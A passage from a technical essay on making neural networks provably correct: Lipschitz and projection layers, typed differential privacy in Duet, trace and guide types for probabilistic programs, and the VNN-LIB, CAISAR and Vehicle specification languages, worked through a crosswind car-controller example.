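| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

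The last model matches the ordinary one when trained on four times as much data, but its bound is too large to be useful for certification. Even a large margin would certify only changes of around 10⁻²⁶⁴, far below the computation's rounding error. The true constant is probably much smaller than the bound, since the model's largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But certification can rely only on a proved bound, which grows multiplicatively with each layer.

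Smaller models did better. A two-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2 and a lower loss than a standard baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may be poorly tuned. For a small image classifier, their method and ordinary training both reached about 45% accuracy, but the bound was 15.2 with their method and 7,618.8 with ordinary training. So a small constant doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it did in the one large language experiment. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

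### Projecting outputs into an allowed set

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change. Other requirements restrict which values the output can take, and a final layer can enforce them. For a single output, the heating controller's cut-off at 1 can become the network's last operation.

For several outputs, the equivalent of this cut-off is a projection, which moves a forbidden output to the nearest allowed one. Suppose the outputs y must satisfy a · y ≤ b for a fixed vector a and number b. The layer returns

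y − (max(a · y − b, 0) / (a · a)) · a.

If y already satisfies the condition, the maximum is 0 and nothing changes. If two pumps may together deliver at most 4 litres and the network outputs (3, 2), the excess is 1 and a · a is 2, so the layer subtracts half a litre from each and returns (2.5, 1.5). *Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations* (2026) uses a layer of this kind to make a learned model of flowing materials satisfy a law of thermodynamics. In *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026), a related layer can keep traffic entering a junction in balance with traffic leaving it.

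Research in 2026 has extended the range of conditions. *CAffNet* (2026) gives a closed formula for any number of conditions A(x) · y ≤ b(x), whose coefficients may depend on the input. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle nonlinear conditions by replacing them with linear approximations and repeatedly correcting the output. They prove that this method meets the conditions to any chosen tolerance if the conditions are regular enough. *LMI-Net* (2026) covers inequalities between matrices and also uses repeated steps, but a fixed number of them. The guarantee thus weakens from exact satisfaction to satisfaction within a tolerance as the conditions become harder.

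An engineer could apply the same correction in code outside the network. Including it during training lets the network adapt to it, but can also leave gradient descent with no signal to reduce an excessive raw output. If the raw output is 3 and the layer returns 1, for example, a small change to the raw output doesn't affect the loss. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) also warns of overfitting, since the network can learn complicated raw outputs that are acceptable only after projection.

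### Sensitivity types

A type checker can work out how the layers' constants combine, which so far a person has had to do. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) presented a language, now known as Fuzz, in which a function's type records its sensitivity. A function is c-sensitive if it magnifies distances by at most c, which is the same as being c-Lipschitz. The type `ℝ ⊸ ℝ` contains the 1-sensitive functions from numbers to numbers.

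The checker essentially counts how often a program uses each variable. The expression x + x uses x twice, so it is 2-sensitive in x. Passing the result to a 3-sensitive function gives a sensitivity of 6, by the same product rule as for layers. Reed and Pierce prove that every well-typed program is at most as sensitive as its type specifies. The count can be too high, as for x − x, which uses x twice but is always 0. Some functions have no finite sensitivity, including x² and the test x > 0, which jumps from false to true at 0.

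These rules don't fit learned weights well. In Duet, a later language described below, multiplying by a number known at type-checking time scales the sensitivity by that number, but a product of two unknown numbers has infinite sensitivity. A network's weights are unknown before training. The checker could still handle a layer that normalises its own weights if the language provided that layer as a built-in operation with a trusted type. The type system would then combine the sensitivity constants set by the layers' designs.

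### Typed differential privacy

Reed and Pierce designed their types for a different purpose, to stop published results from revealing facts about individuals. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients over 40. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so modest random noise hides whether any particular person is in the data. The noise has to be proportional to this maximum change, which is the count's sensitivity.

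The formal version of this is differential privacy. A randomised program K is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[K(y) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, each result has almost the same probability with either version of the record. K can be a program that trains a network and returns its weights.

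*Duet* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2019) presents a language whose type checker can prove that a training program is differentially private. The language has one set of types for sensitivity and another for privacy, and operations that add noise connect the two. The programmer states the largest sensitivity the noise must cover. If the stated value is 1 but the program adds the noise to x + x, which has sensitivity 2 in x, the checker rejects the program because the noise would be too small.

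In private gradient descent, each step computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. The gradients of deep networks have no known limit, so the program computes one gradient for each of m training records, shortens any that is longer than 1 and averages them. One person's record can then move the average only by an amount proportional to 1/m. The program adds matching noise and updates the weights. If every step is (ε, δ)-private, Duet derives a total for k steps of

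(2ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)), kδ + δ′),

where the programmer chooses δ′. For 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the first number is about 0.30, while simply adding up the steps would give 1. Apart from the small δ term, changing one record can therefore make no set of possible weights more than about 1.35 times as likely.

Near and colleagues wrote nine such programs, each 21 to 125 lines long, and Duet checked each one in under 4 milliseconds. The checker is this fast because it never reads the data or the weights. Its proof covers every dataset and every run of the program, but assumes that the built-in operations for noise and gradients are correct.

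The guarantee also covers anything later computed from the weights, including the model's answers. It applies to single records, so someone who contributed many gets weaker protection, and it doesn't hide patterns in the data as a whole. It also doesn't ensure that the model is accurate, fair or robust. A model that ignored its training data would be perfectly private, and limiting how the weights respond to the training data doesn't limit how the outputs respond to the inputs.

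### How far construction can go

Even some properties that seem to need a verifier can hold by construction. For the ACAS Xu requirement about an aircraft directly ahead, a final layer could test whether the five measurements lie in the relevant intervals and, if they do, remove "clear of conflict" from the choice. The loan requirement relates two runs of a network, but it can hold by construction too. If the program evaluates f once with each gender filled in and averages the results, two applicants who differ only in gender get the same score for any weights.

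More generally, even a complicated contract on inputs and outputs can hold by construction if a program can compute, for every input, at least one output that satisfies it. But the layer ensures only that the output is allowed, so the aircraft controller's second choice of advisory may still be bad.

In principle, these constructions need not rule out any useful function that has the required property. Besides the result for monotone networks, Brau and colleagues report a proof that a certain kind of 1-Lipschitz ReLU network can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Such theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them in a network of practical size. The figures for ImageNet and internet text are better evidence of what engineers would give up today.

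The objection is right about properties that nobody can write down, such as labelling every dog as a dog. Robustness doesn't solve this problem, because a certified radius shows that an answer is stable, even if it is wrong. If a 1-Lipschitz network confidently labels a cat as a dog, its certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every picture within the radius.

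## Probabilistic programming languages

Duet's types check programs that add random noise to protect people's data. Programs in a probabilistic programming language instead use random choices to represent uncertainty. The programmer describes how the data could have arisen, including the unknown quantities behind them, and the language computes likely values for those quantities from the observed data.

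Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, use an example much like this:

```
v = sample Normal(0, 5)
if v > 0:  observe 0 from Normal(1, 1)
else:      observe 0 from Normal(-2, 1)
```

Normal(m, s) is the bell-shaped distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Think of v as an unknown quantity and of the observation as the reading of a noisy instrument, which shows about 1 when v is positive and about −2 otherwise. Before anyone looks at the instrument, v is positive with probability ½. The instrument then shows 0, which is one standard deviation from 1 and two from −2. Bayes' rule gives

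P(v > 0, given a reading of 0) = exp(−1/2) / (exp(−1/2) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.82.

The posterior is the distribution of the unknowns given the observations, and inference is the task of computing it. For most programs the posterior has no formula this simple, so inference algorithms approximate it. Many of them use a second program, the guide, which proposes values for the unknowns. Importance sampling draws many values from the guide and weights each by how much more likely it is under the model than under the guide. Variational inference uses a guide with adjustable parameters, such as θ in Normal(θ, 1), and tunes them by gradient descent to bring the guide's distribution as close to the posterior as possible.

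### Networks in the model and in the guide

Pyro, a probabilistic language built on PyTorch, lets programmers put neural networks in either program. *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a machine with a hidden state. At each step, the program draws the new state from Normal(f(previous state), 1) and observes a reading from Normal(g(new state), 1). Both f and g can be neural networks trained on data.

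A network in the guide takes the observations as input and returns the parameters of a distribution, such as its mean and standard deviation. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but afterwards one run gives a proposal for a new observation. A variational autoencoder has a network in the model that turns a short vector of unknowns into a picture, and another in the guide that turns a picture into a distribution over such vectors.

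The weights of these networks affect which values are likely, but often don't affect a distribution's support, the set of values it can produce. For example, Normal(m, s) can produce any real number, whatever mean m and positive standard deviation s the network returns. When the weights don't affect the support, a compiler can compare the supports of the model and the guide before training starts.

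### When the model and the guide disagree

Suppose the posterior is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0, but the guide draws values uniformly between 0 and 1. Importance sampling draws u₁, …, u_N from the guide. The guide's density is 1, so each value gets the weight wᵢ = φ(uᵢ), where φ is the normal density. The usual self-normalised estimate of the mean is

(w₁u₁ + … + w_N u_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N).

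As N grows, this converges to the mean of the part of the normal distribution between 0 and 1, which is

(φ(0) − φ(1)) / 0.3413 = (0.3989 − 0.2420) / 0.3413 ≈ 0.46.

The correct answer is 0, but drawing more samples brings the estimate closer to 0.46. The common check for whether a few samples carry most of the weight would not reveal the error, because all the weights lie between 0.24 and 0.40, so N samples count as about 0.98 · N equally weighted ones.

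Variational inference goes wrong when the guide can propose values that are impossible under the model. Suppose v is always positive in the model and the guide is Normal(1, 1). Zero is one standard deviation below the guide's mean, so about 16% of its samples are negative. Variational inference minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(v)/p(v)) over samples from the guide, where q is the guide's density and p the posterior's. For the negative samples, p(v) is 0 and the logarithm is infinite, so the average is infinite. If the guide's mean is moved to 5, the objective is still infinite, but only about three samples in ten million are negative, so a training run may never draw one.

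Importance sampling therefore needs a guide that can propose every value the posterior allows, while variational inference needs a guide that proposes only values the posterior allows. A guide with the same support as the posterior meets both requirements, but requiring equal supports rules out some usable model-guide pairs. For example, Normal(1, 1) is a valid guide for importance sampling from the positive-only model, although 16% of its samples are negative and get weight 0.

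### Trace types

A trace is a record of the random choices a program made in one run, such as v = 2.3. According to Pyro's tutorial *SVI Part I*, every unknown in the model needs a choice with the same name in the guide, though the distributions can differ. An ordinary function type describes only a program's arguments and result, so it doesn't record any of this.

*Trace types and denotational semantics for sound programmable inference in probabilistic languages* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2020) extends the type of a probabilistic program to also describe its possible traces. In simplified notation, the positive-only model has the trace type {v : ℝ₊} and the Normal(1, 1) guide has {v : ℝ}. These types don't match, so the checker rejects the pair without drawing a sample. Lew and colleagues prove that well-typed inference programs are sound for several families of algorithms, including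 importance sampling and variational inference.

Other trace types record more or less detail. In *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023), a trace type is a list of the distributions from which the program samples. Programs that sample from normal distributions with different means can therefore have different trace types, even though the distributions have the same support.

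Trace types have trouble with programs whose choices depend on earlier choices. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) gives a model that first draws a positive number x. If x < 2, the model goes straight to the observation. Otherwise it first draws a number y between 0 and 1, so a trace contains y only when x is at least 2. A checker can't determine whether x < 2 before the program runs, and Lew and colleagues' system rejects such programs even when the guide is right. The system does allow programs to pick a branch at random and to use loops with no fixed limit, but it doesn't allow general recursion.

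### Guide types

Wang and colleagues solve this problem by running the model and the guide side by side and letting them exchange messages. The guide sends the values it draws, and the model replies with the branch it takes. A guide type describes the order and kinds of these messages. For the model with x and y it is

ℝ₊ ∧ (1 & (ℝ₍₀,₁₎ ∧ 1)).

The symbol ∧ means the guide sends a value and the exchange continues, & means the guide waits for the model to signal which of two branches it took, and 1 ends the exchange. So the guide sends a positive x and waits. If x < 2, the exchange ends. Otherwise, the guide sends a y between 0 and 1.

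Programmers don't have to write these types. The checker goes through each program from last line to first, starting with the type 1 and adding a message for each random choice or branch. It accepts the pair if both programs have the same guide type. Wang and colleagues prove that the posterior and the guide then give non-zero probability to the same sets of traces, provided the observation is possible under the model.

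A guide that draws x from a Poisson distribution fails the check because it sends only whole numbers. A guide that uses a private test to decide whether to send y also fails, because both branches of a private test must send the same kinds of messages. The branches can use different probabilities, though. In one example, the model has a yes-or-no variable for whether a data point is an outlier, and the guide usually proposes the opposite of the previous answer. It proposes "yes" with probability 0.1 if the previous answer was "yes" and 0.9 if it was "no". Both branches send one yes-or-no value, so the guide passes.

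The method also covers recursion. One model generates random arithmetic expressions by either drawing a number or calling itself twice and adding the results. The number of random choices has no limit, but the guide type can still describe them because it can refer to itself, as the program does.

Wang and colleagues' checker found types for 25 of 29 example programs, compared with 18 for Lew and colleagues' system, and usually took only a few milliseconds. The compiled programs ran nearly as fast as handwritten Pyro code. For example, inference on a variational autoencoder took 35.0 seconds, compared with 32.7 for the handwritten version. The guide must make its choices in the same order as the model, a restriction that trace types don't have. The proofs cover the core language but not the prototype compiler to Pyro, so users have to trust the compiler.

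### Bugs in Pyro's examples

Types only help people who program in a language that has them. Lee and colleagues instead wrote an analyser that takes existing Pyro code and checks whether the supports of a model and its guide match. They ran it on eight examples from Pyro's website, and six passed. The slowest check took about four seconds, for an image model whose guide has about six million parameters. The analyser doesn't need their values.

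One of the two rejected examples has a real bug. It fits a line to data points with an unknown noise level, sigma. The model draws sigma uniformly between 0 and 10, but the guide draws it from Normal(loc, 0.05), which can produce negative values, so the variational objective has no finite value. Because loc starts at 1, 20 standard deviations above zero, training would practically never draw a negative sigma unless loc came close to zero. This may be why the bug had gone unnoticed.

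The obvious repair, letting the guide draw sigma uniformly between 0 and 10 too, makes the supports match but leaves the objective infinite. For a data point at distance d from the line, the logarithm of the model's density contains the term −d²/(2 · sigma²), and the average of 1/sigma² from 0 to 10 is infinite. A checker that compares only supports would accept this repair.

The analyser rejected the other example, a model of topics in documents, because the guide proposes a single fixed value where the model has a continuous distribution. This is invalid for variational inference, but the programmers were using Pyro's variational engine to run a different algorithm, for which the code is correct.

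Lee and colleagues also ran their analyser on 39 small tests from Pyro's test suite. It crashed on eight. In two others it accepted pairs that Pyro's developers had labelled invalid, but inspection showed that the pairs were correct. These samples are too small to show how common such bugs are, but they show that experts sometimes misjudge which pairs match.

Training can fail even when the objective is finite. For the instrument program, suppose the guide draws v uniformly between θ − 1 and θ + 1, with θ starting at 3. The score estimator, a standard algorithm, computes each gradient estimate from how the log of the guide's density, q(v), changes with θ at the sampled values. Since q(v) is ½ everywhere inside the interval, each estimate is zero and θ stays at 3, although its best value is 1. Lee and colleagues give further conditions that rule out such cases, but the analyser they tested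 checks only the supports. Wang and colleagues also describe their guarantee for variational inference as partial.

### Proofs about the inference code

Sound inference also depends on the code that computes a program's density, a function that returns how likely a given trace is. Inference algorithms need the density to compare traces. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) proves that an automatic translation from programs to density functions is correct. For example, the density function must return 0 for a trace that lacks a value the program always draws.

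More recent work focuses on speed. *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) further translates density functions into incremental versions. Its program types still have one part for the returned value and another for the trace.

GenJAX, a probabilistic language for the JAX library, runs many copies of a model or an inference algorithm in parallel. If a model's trace contains two numbers, a and b, the trace of N parallel copies contains two arrays of length N. The type of a trace can therefore include the shape of each value as well as its name.

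Lim and colleagues speed up loops in Pyro models by running all the iterations at once, even if some depend on the results of others. The first pass uses guesses for results that don't exist yet. The program repeats the pass until the results stop changing, and Lim and colleagues prove that the final results equal those of the original loop. Their method handled all eight models they tried and was 1.1 to 6 times as fast as an existing one, which failed on some of the models.

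*Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs with User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (Böck and Cito, 2026) presents a way to determine, before a program runs, which random choices depend on which others. Böck and Cito prove that the program's density splits into one factor for each sampling statement in the program text, even if loops execute a statement many times. An algorithm that changes one choice then needs to recompute only the factors that depend on it. They prove that this optimisation and two related ones are correct.

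All of these proofs are about the stated model and hold for any weights in its networks. They show that faster code computes the same density, which matters because a wrong density would give wrong answers even with a perfectly matched guide.

### How close the answer is

The instrument program and its guide Normal(θ, 1) have the same support, the objective is finite, and gradient descent can find the best θ, which is about 2.0. With that θ, the guide gives v > 0 a probability of about 98%, but the correct value is 82%. The guide's standard deviation is fixed at 1, so it is too narrow to cover both the positive and the negative values. The supports match for a bad θ as well as for the best one, so a type that records only supports is the same for both. When a network provides the guide's parameters, the distance between the guide and the posterior depends on the network's weights.

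In importance sampling, a matching guide ensures that the estimate converges as the number of samples grows. The estimate can still be poor after a very large number of samples if the guide rarely proposes the values that contribute most to it.

Some recent work proves limits on particular errors. An algorithm that simulates a loop has to stop somewhere, even if the loop has no limit. *Parallelizable Feynman–Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Boreale and Collodi, 2026) proves bounds on the true answer using only runs of a fixed length. Suppose a loop without observations ends with probability ½ on each pass. After ten passes, a run has a 1/1,024 chance of being unfinished, so ignoring unfinished runs changes the probability of any outcome by at most that amount. Boreale and Collodi use their bounds to justify particle filtering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which researchers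 also use to control language models. Particle filtering simulates many copies of the program and repeatedly drops those that fit the observations badly. The bounds cover the error from stopping early, but for the random error from using finitely many copies, the theorem guarantees only convergence as the number of copies grows.

Types can remove the approximation altogether for some programs. In *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs*, Wu, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) present SLICE, which finds continuous values that a program only ever compares with constants. Take a program that draws x from Normal(0, 1) and returns the answer to "x < 0.1?" if x < 0.8, and to "x < 2?" otherwise. All that matters is which of four intervals contains x:

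| Interval | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0.5398 | true |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2483 | false |
| 0.8 to 2 | 0.1891 | true |
| 2 and above | 0.0228 | false |

The type of x includes the thresholds 0.1, 0.8 and 2. SLICE uses them to replace the normal distribution with a choice among four outcomes, and existing tools for discrete programs then compute the probability of "true", about 0.729. Wu and colleagues prove that the replacement preserves the probabilities of true and false results, including in programs that use recursion and pass functions as arguments.

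In exchange, SLICE restricts what programs can express. They can't do arithmetic on continuous values, so they can't pass those values through a neural network. SLICE also can't discretise a comparison between two unknown continuous values. Nor can it use an exact reading from a continuous instrument, because any single reading has probability zero. A programmer would have to replace "the reading is 0" with a narrow interval around 0.

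### Whether the model fits the world

Even exact inference answers only the question that the model poses. In the instrument program, the programmer assumed that the instrument shows about 1 when v is positive. If the real instrument shows about 3 in that case, a reading of 0 is three standard deviations away, and the correct probability that v is positive is

exp(−9/2) / (exp(−9/2) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.08.

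The program would still report 82%. Changing the 1 to a 3 in the code leaves the support of every random choice the same, so a checker that compares supports accepts both versions. To find out which one is right, someone has to test the instrument on known values of v.

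## Specification languages for trained networks

Before a verifier can prove that a steering controller keeps a car on the road, someone has to write that property in a form the verifier accepts. Writing properties in the standard format is so laborious that researchers have designed languages to generate them.

### The trouble with VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the query language of the annual verification competition. The network comes in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. In version 1.0, each number in the network's input and output has its own variable, and a query is a list of conditions on these variables.

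A robustness property that takes one line in mathematics can take a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of such a file for an image classifier with 792 inputs and 10 outputs. The format has no way to express "no input changes by more than ε", so the file needs a lower and an upper bound for each input, 1,584 in all. The whole file covers only the inputs near a single image. VNN-LIB also doesn't let users name a condition and reuse it.

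Because solvers search for counterexamples, users also have to negate the property by hand. To prove that a picture of a 7 keeps its label, the user asks the solver for a nearby picture on which another label scores at least as high. A user who negates the property incorrectly gets a proof of the wrong property.

Version 1.0 allows only one network with one input and one output. Checking that a loan decision ignores gender requires comparing two runs of the same network, so users had to merge two copies of it into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the solver then checks a different file from the one that people deploy. The solver also can't reuse the bounds it finds for one copy when it analyzes the other.

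Version 1.0 also lacked a formal definition of its syntax and meaning, and developers of different solvers implemented incompatible variants. ONNX has the same weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described convolution in one sentence, only as an operator that takes a tensor and a filter and computes the output.

Several of these complaints are now out of date. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version that supports several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on hidden layers. For the loan requirement, a user can declare the network twice and mark the second declaration as `equal-to` the first, so the solver can treat them as copies. Roy and colleagues defined the syntax, types and meaning of queries, and formalised these definitions in the proof assistant Agda. The definitions do not specify which function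 an ONNX file computes, so someone still has to supply that.

Version 2.0 still describes tensors one element at a time, so the robustness file stays about as long. The length matters less if a compiler writes the file, as it does for the languages CAISAR and Vehicle.

### CAISAR

CAISAR is an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA-List. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a language in which users can load networks and datasets from files, apply networks to vectors and write "for all" statements. One nine-line example requires that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125 when their five inputs are between 0 and 1. CAISAR can translate specifications for nine solvers, including winners of the competition.

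Most solvers accept only simple conditions on one network, so CAISAR moves the rest of the specification into the network. In the example, it can build a new network that runs both originals on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. The solver then only has to show that the new network's output lies between −0.125 and 0.125.

This method also lets engineers write properties in their own units. The first property of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, concerns an aircraft at least 55,947.691 feet away. The usual benchmark files contain scaled values because the networks expect scaled inputs. A CAISAR user writes the original numbers and the scaling formula, and CAISAR adds the scaling to the network as extra operations.

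The extra operations make the queries much harder to solve. Alberti and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu properties with and without the scaling inside the network. The solver PyRAT settled six without it but only two with it. Another solver, nnenum, settled all ten without it and seven with it, crashing on the other three. The standard version of Marabou couldn't process the enlarged networks at all, and Marabou's Python version reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none. CAISAR sends one specification to many solvers, so users can discover such faults.

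Properties of two networks were even harder to prove, and every solver ran out of time on the nine-line example. A better language therefore lets people specify more properties, but the solvers still limit which ones they can prove. CEA-List names users at the Technical University of Dortmund and the University of Edinburgh.

### A car in a crosswind

Vehicle also lets users write in their own units, but it does so by rewriting the condition, without changing the network. It can then pass the result to a proof assistant for use as one step in a proof about a larger system. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide.

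A crosswind pushes the car sideways. At each time step, a small network changes the car's sideways velocity. Its inputs are the current reading x and the previous reading y of a position sensor, both in metres from the middle of the road. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The model of the car is:

- new wind = wind + shift
- new position = position + velocity + new wind
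- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)

The car must never leave the road, however long it drives. For this, the network has to satisfy one condition. Whenever x and y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

A calculation shows why this is enough. Let p be the car's previous position and p′ its current one, with sensor errors e and e′, so that y = p + e and x = p′ + e′. The car moved by p′ − p in the last step. If its velocity and the wind stayed the same, it would move by that amount again and reach 2p′ − p. But the controller changes the velocity by c and the wind shifts by d, so the next position is 2p′ − p + c + d.

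The condition means that c = −2x + y + r for some r smaller than 1.25 in size. Substituting this, the next position is

2p′ − p − 2(p′ + e′) + (p + e) + r + d = −2e′ + e + r + d.

The old positions cancel. The remaining terms sum to less than 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 in absolute value, so the car is still on the road. Its next sensor reading is at most 3.25 from the centre, so the condition applies again. If the car starts in the middle with no wind and no sideways velocity, the first step moves it by at most 1 metre, and the argument covers every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem in Agda by induction over the list of wind shifts and sensor errors.

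### From metres to solver queries

In Vehicle, the condition on the network looks like this, slightly shortened:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

safeInput x = -3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and
              -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25

safeOutput x =
  let v = controller (normalise x) ! 0 in
  -1.25 < v + 2 * (x ! 0) - (x ! 1) < 1.25

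@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The expression `x ! 0` is the first entry of x, here the current reading. The specification includes `normalise` because the network takes inputs between 0 and 1, while readings range from −4 to 4. The function turns −3.25 into 0.75/8 = 0.09375 and 3.25 into 7.25/8 = 0.90625.

Marabou works with the network's own inputs, x₀ and x₁, and its output y₀. Vehicle therefore replaces the current reading with 8x₀ − 4 and the previous one with 8x₁ − 4. Twice the first minus the second becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. The property fails if the whole sum is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25, and Vehicle writes one query for each case:

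| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 | 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 |
| Previous reading | 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625 | 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625 |
| Violation | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 | −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25 |

If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the condition. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into readings in metres. A road engineer could check the specification without knowing anything about networks, but she wouldn't know what 2.75 and 5.25 meant.

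### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three lemmas that apply to any program with a network inside. Let f be the network and s the surrounding program. A function e, the embedding, turns real-world quantities into the network's inputs, and a function u turns its outputs back. Applying e, then f, then u is written u ∘ f ∘ e. Three properties play a part: Ψ is what the whole system must do, Φ is what it needs from the component in real-world units, and Ξ is the matching condition on the bare network. The lemmas are:

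1. For every function h, Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)).
2. For every network g, Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
3. Ξ(f).

For the car, Ψ means that it stays on the road, Φ is the condition expressed in metres, and Ξ means that neither query has a solution. The embedding maps x to (x + 4)/8, and u returns its input unchanged. Only lemma 3 depends on the network's weights.

Lemma 2 takes a few lines of algebra for the car, but in general neither network solvers nor proof assistants handle it well. Network solvers can't analyze arbitrary code in e and u. Proof assistants can, but for images Ξ may involve tens of thousands of inputs, and a person would have to write it out and work with it. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this lemma the embedding gap. People without a tool like Vehicle usually write the property three times, for the training program, the solver and the proof assistant, and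 judge by eye whether the versions agree.

Cordeiro and colleagues give an example that goes beyond a change of units. Suppose an input can be "no" or "yes", which the embedding turns into 0 and 1. Restricting the input to 0 or 1 adds a case distinction, and many such distinctions make verification very slow, so people usually allow every value from 0 to 1. The solver may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to no real input.

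Alberti and colleagues present CAISAR as bridging the embedding gap, but Daggitt and colleagues write that it doesn't solve the problem. The two groups seem to mean different things. CAISAR connects real-world units with the network's scaled inputs, but it can't export the result to a proof assistant. An engineer who wants to use the result in a proof of lemma 1 has to copy it by hand.

### What the type checker contributes

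Vehicle's dependent types catch indexing errors and mismatched dimensions. For example, the type `Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]` lets the checker reject `x ! 2`, because a tensor of size 2 has only entries 0 and 1. Like other shape types, these types don't prove that the car is safe, because a network that steers it off the road can still type-check. The solver has to rule out such a network.

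The type checker can also show why the solver can't handle a specification. Marabou handles only linear conditions and only questions of the form "is there an input such that…", which rules out properties that multiply two unknown quantities or have the form "for every x there is a y". Some specifications are more than 300 lines long, so a user who saw only a refusal would have to search for the cause. Vehicle therefore runs its type checker a second time, with different rules that track where an expression stops being linear. For instance, the sum of two linear expressions is linear, but their product generally isn't. Vehicle can then use the typing steps to identify which part of the specification caused the problem and report it to the user.

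*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same checker for exports. Agda distinguishes a test that a program can run from a statement that needs a proof. Vehicle users don't have to know this distinction, because the checker works out that the condition in "if x ≤ 0" must be a test and that a property starting with "for all" must be a statement.

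### Training on the specification

Training on data alone often doesn't teach a network a property like Ξ, so Vehicle can compile the specification into a loss function. It does this with differentiable logic, which replaces "true" and "false" with a number that measures how badly a condition fails. In one common version, a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), and "and" becomes addition.

For the car, the loss at a pair of readings x and y could be max(|c + 2x − y| − 1.25, 0), where c is the network's output. If x = 2, y = 1 and c = −1, then c + 2x − y is 2 and the loss is 0.75. Gradient descent would lower the output, and at c = −2 the loss would be 0. Vehicle's users can add such a loss to ordinary training on data or apply it afterwards.

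Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the loss and the solver queries are equivalent in a general sense, so training and verification target the same property. But the trained network can still violate that property, because training evaluates the loss at only finitely many points. For example, the small network from earlier, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x), must output at most 1 for x between 0 and 1. With the weights (1, 1.3), the loss is 0 at x = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but f(1) = 1.3. Training can also end with a loss above 0, particularly if a function that violates the property fits the data better.

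Guaranteeing the property through this kind of training is an open problem. Cordeiro and colleagues mention training methods with stronger guarantees, but these usually support only a limited range of properties. Training on the specification makes the solver more likely to succeed, but the solver is still needed.

The car's condition is simple enough to guarantee by construction. A final layer could limit the network's raw output to the range from −1.2 to 1.2 and then add −2x + y. The network could still be trained to make the ride smoother within those limits. A specification language is more useful when no such layer is available or when the network already exists.

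### What Agda has to trust

When verification succeeds, Vehicle generates an Agda file that states the condition on the controller. The file declares the controller itself as a postulate, a function with a type but no definition, so Agda never reads the weights. When Agda checks the file, it calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result and compares the network file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one it recorded. If someone has retrained the network, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails.

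Agda checks lemma 1. For the rest, the trusted base includes Marabou, the stored results and Vehicle's translations into queries and into Agda. As of 2025, Daggitt and colleagues had formalised the translation into queries but not the one into Agda. Their proof for the newer export method is on paper and assumes that the type checker and other parts of the compiler are correct. Certificates could remove Marabou from the trusted base, but Vehicle doesn't use them yet. The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real car's computer rounds.

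Vehicle can now export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in all four provers. Only the Agda and Rocq versions look up the stored result. In Isabelle/HOL, the network's condition is an explicit assumption of the theorem, and in Imandra it is an axiom. If someone retrains the network, neither Isabelle/HOL nor Imandra will report that the condition might no longer hold.

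### A drug-dosing controller

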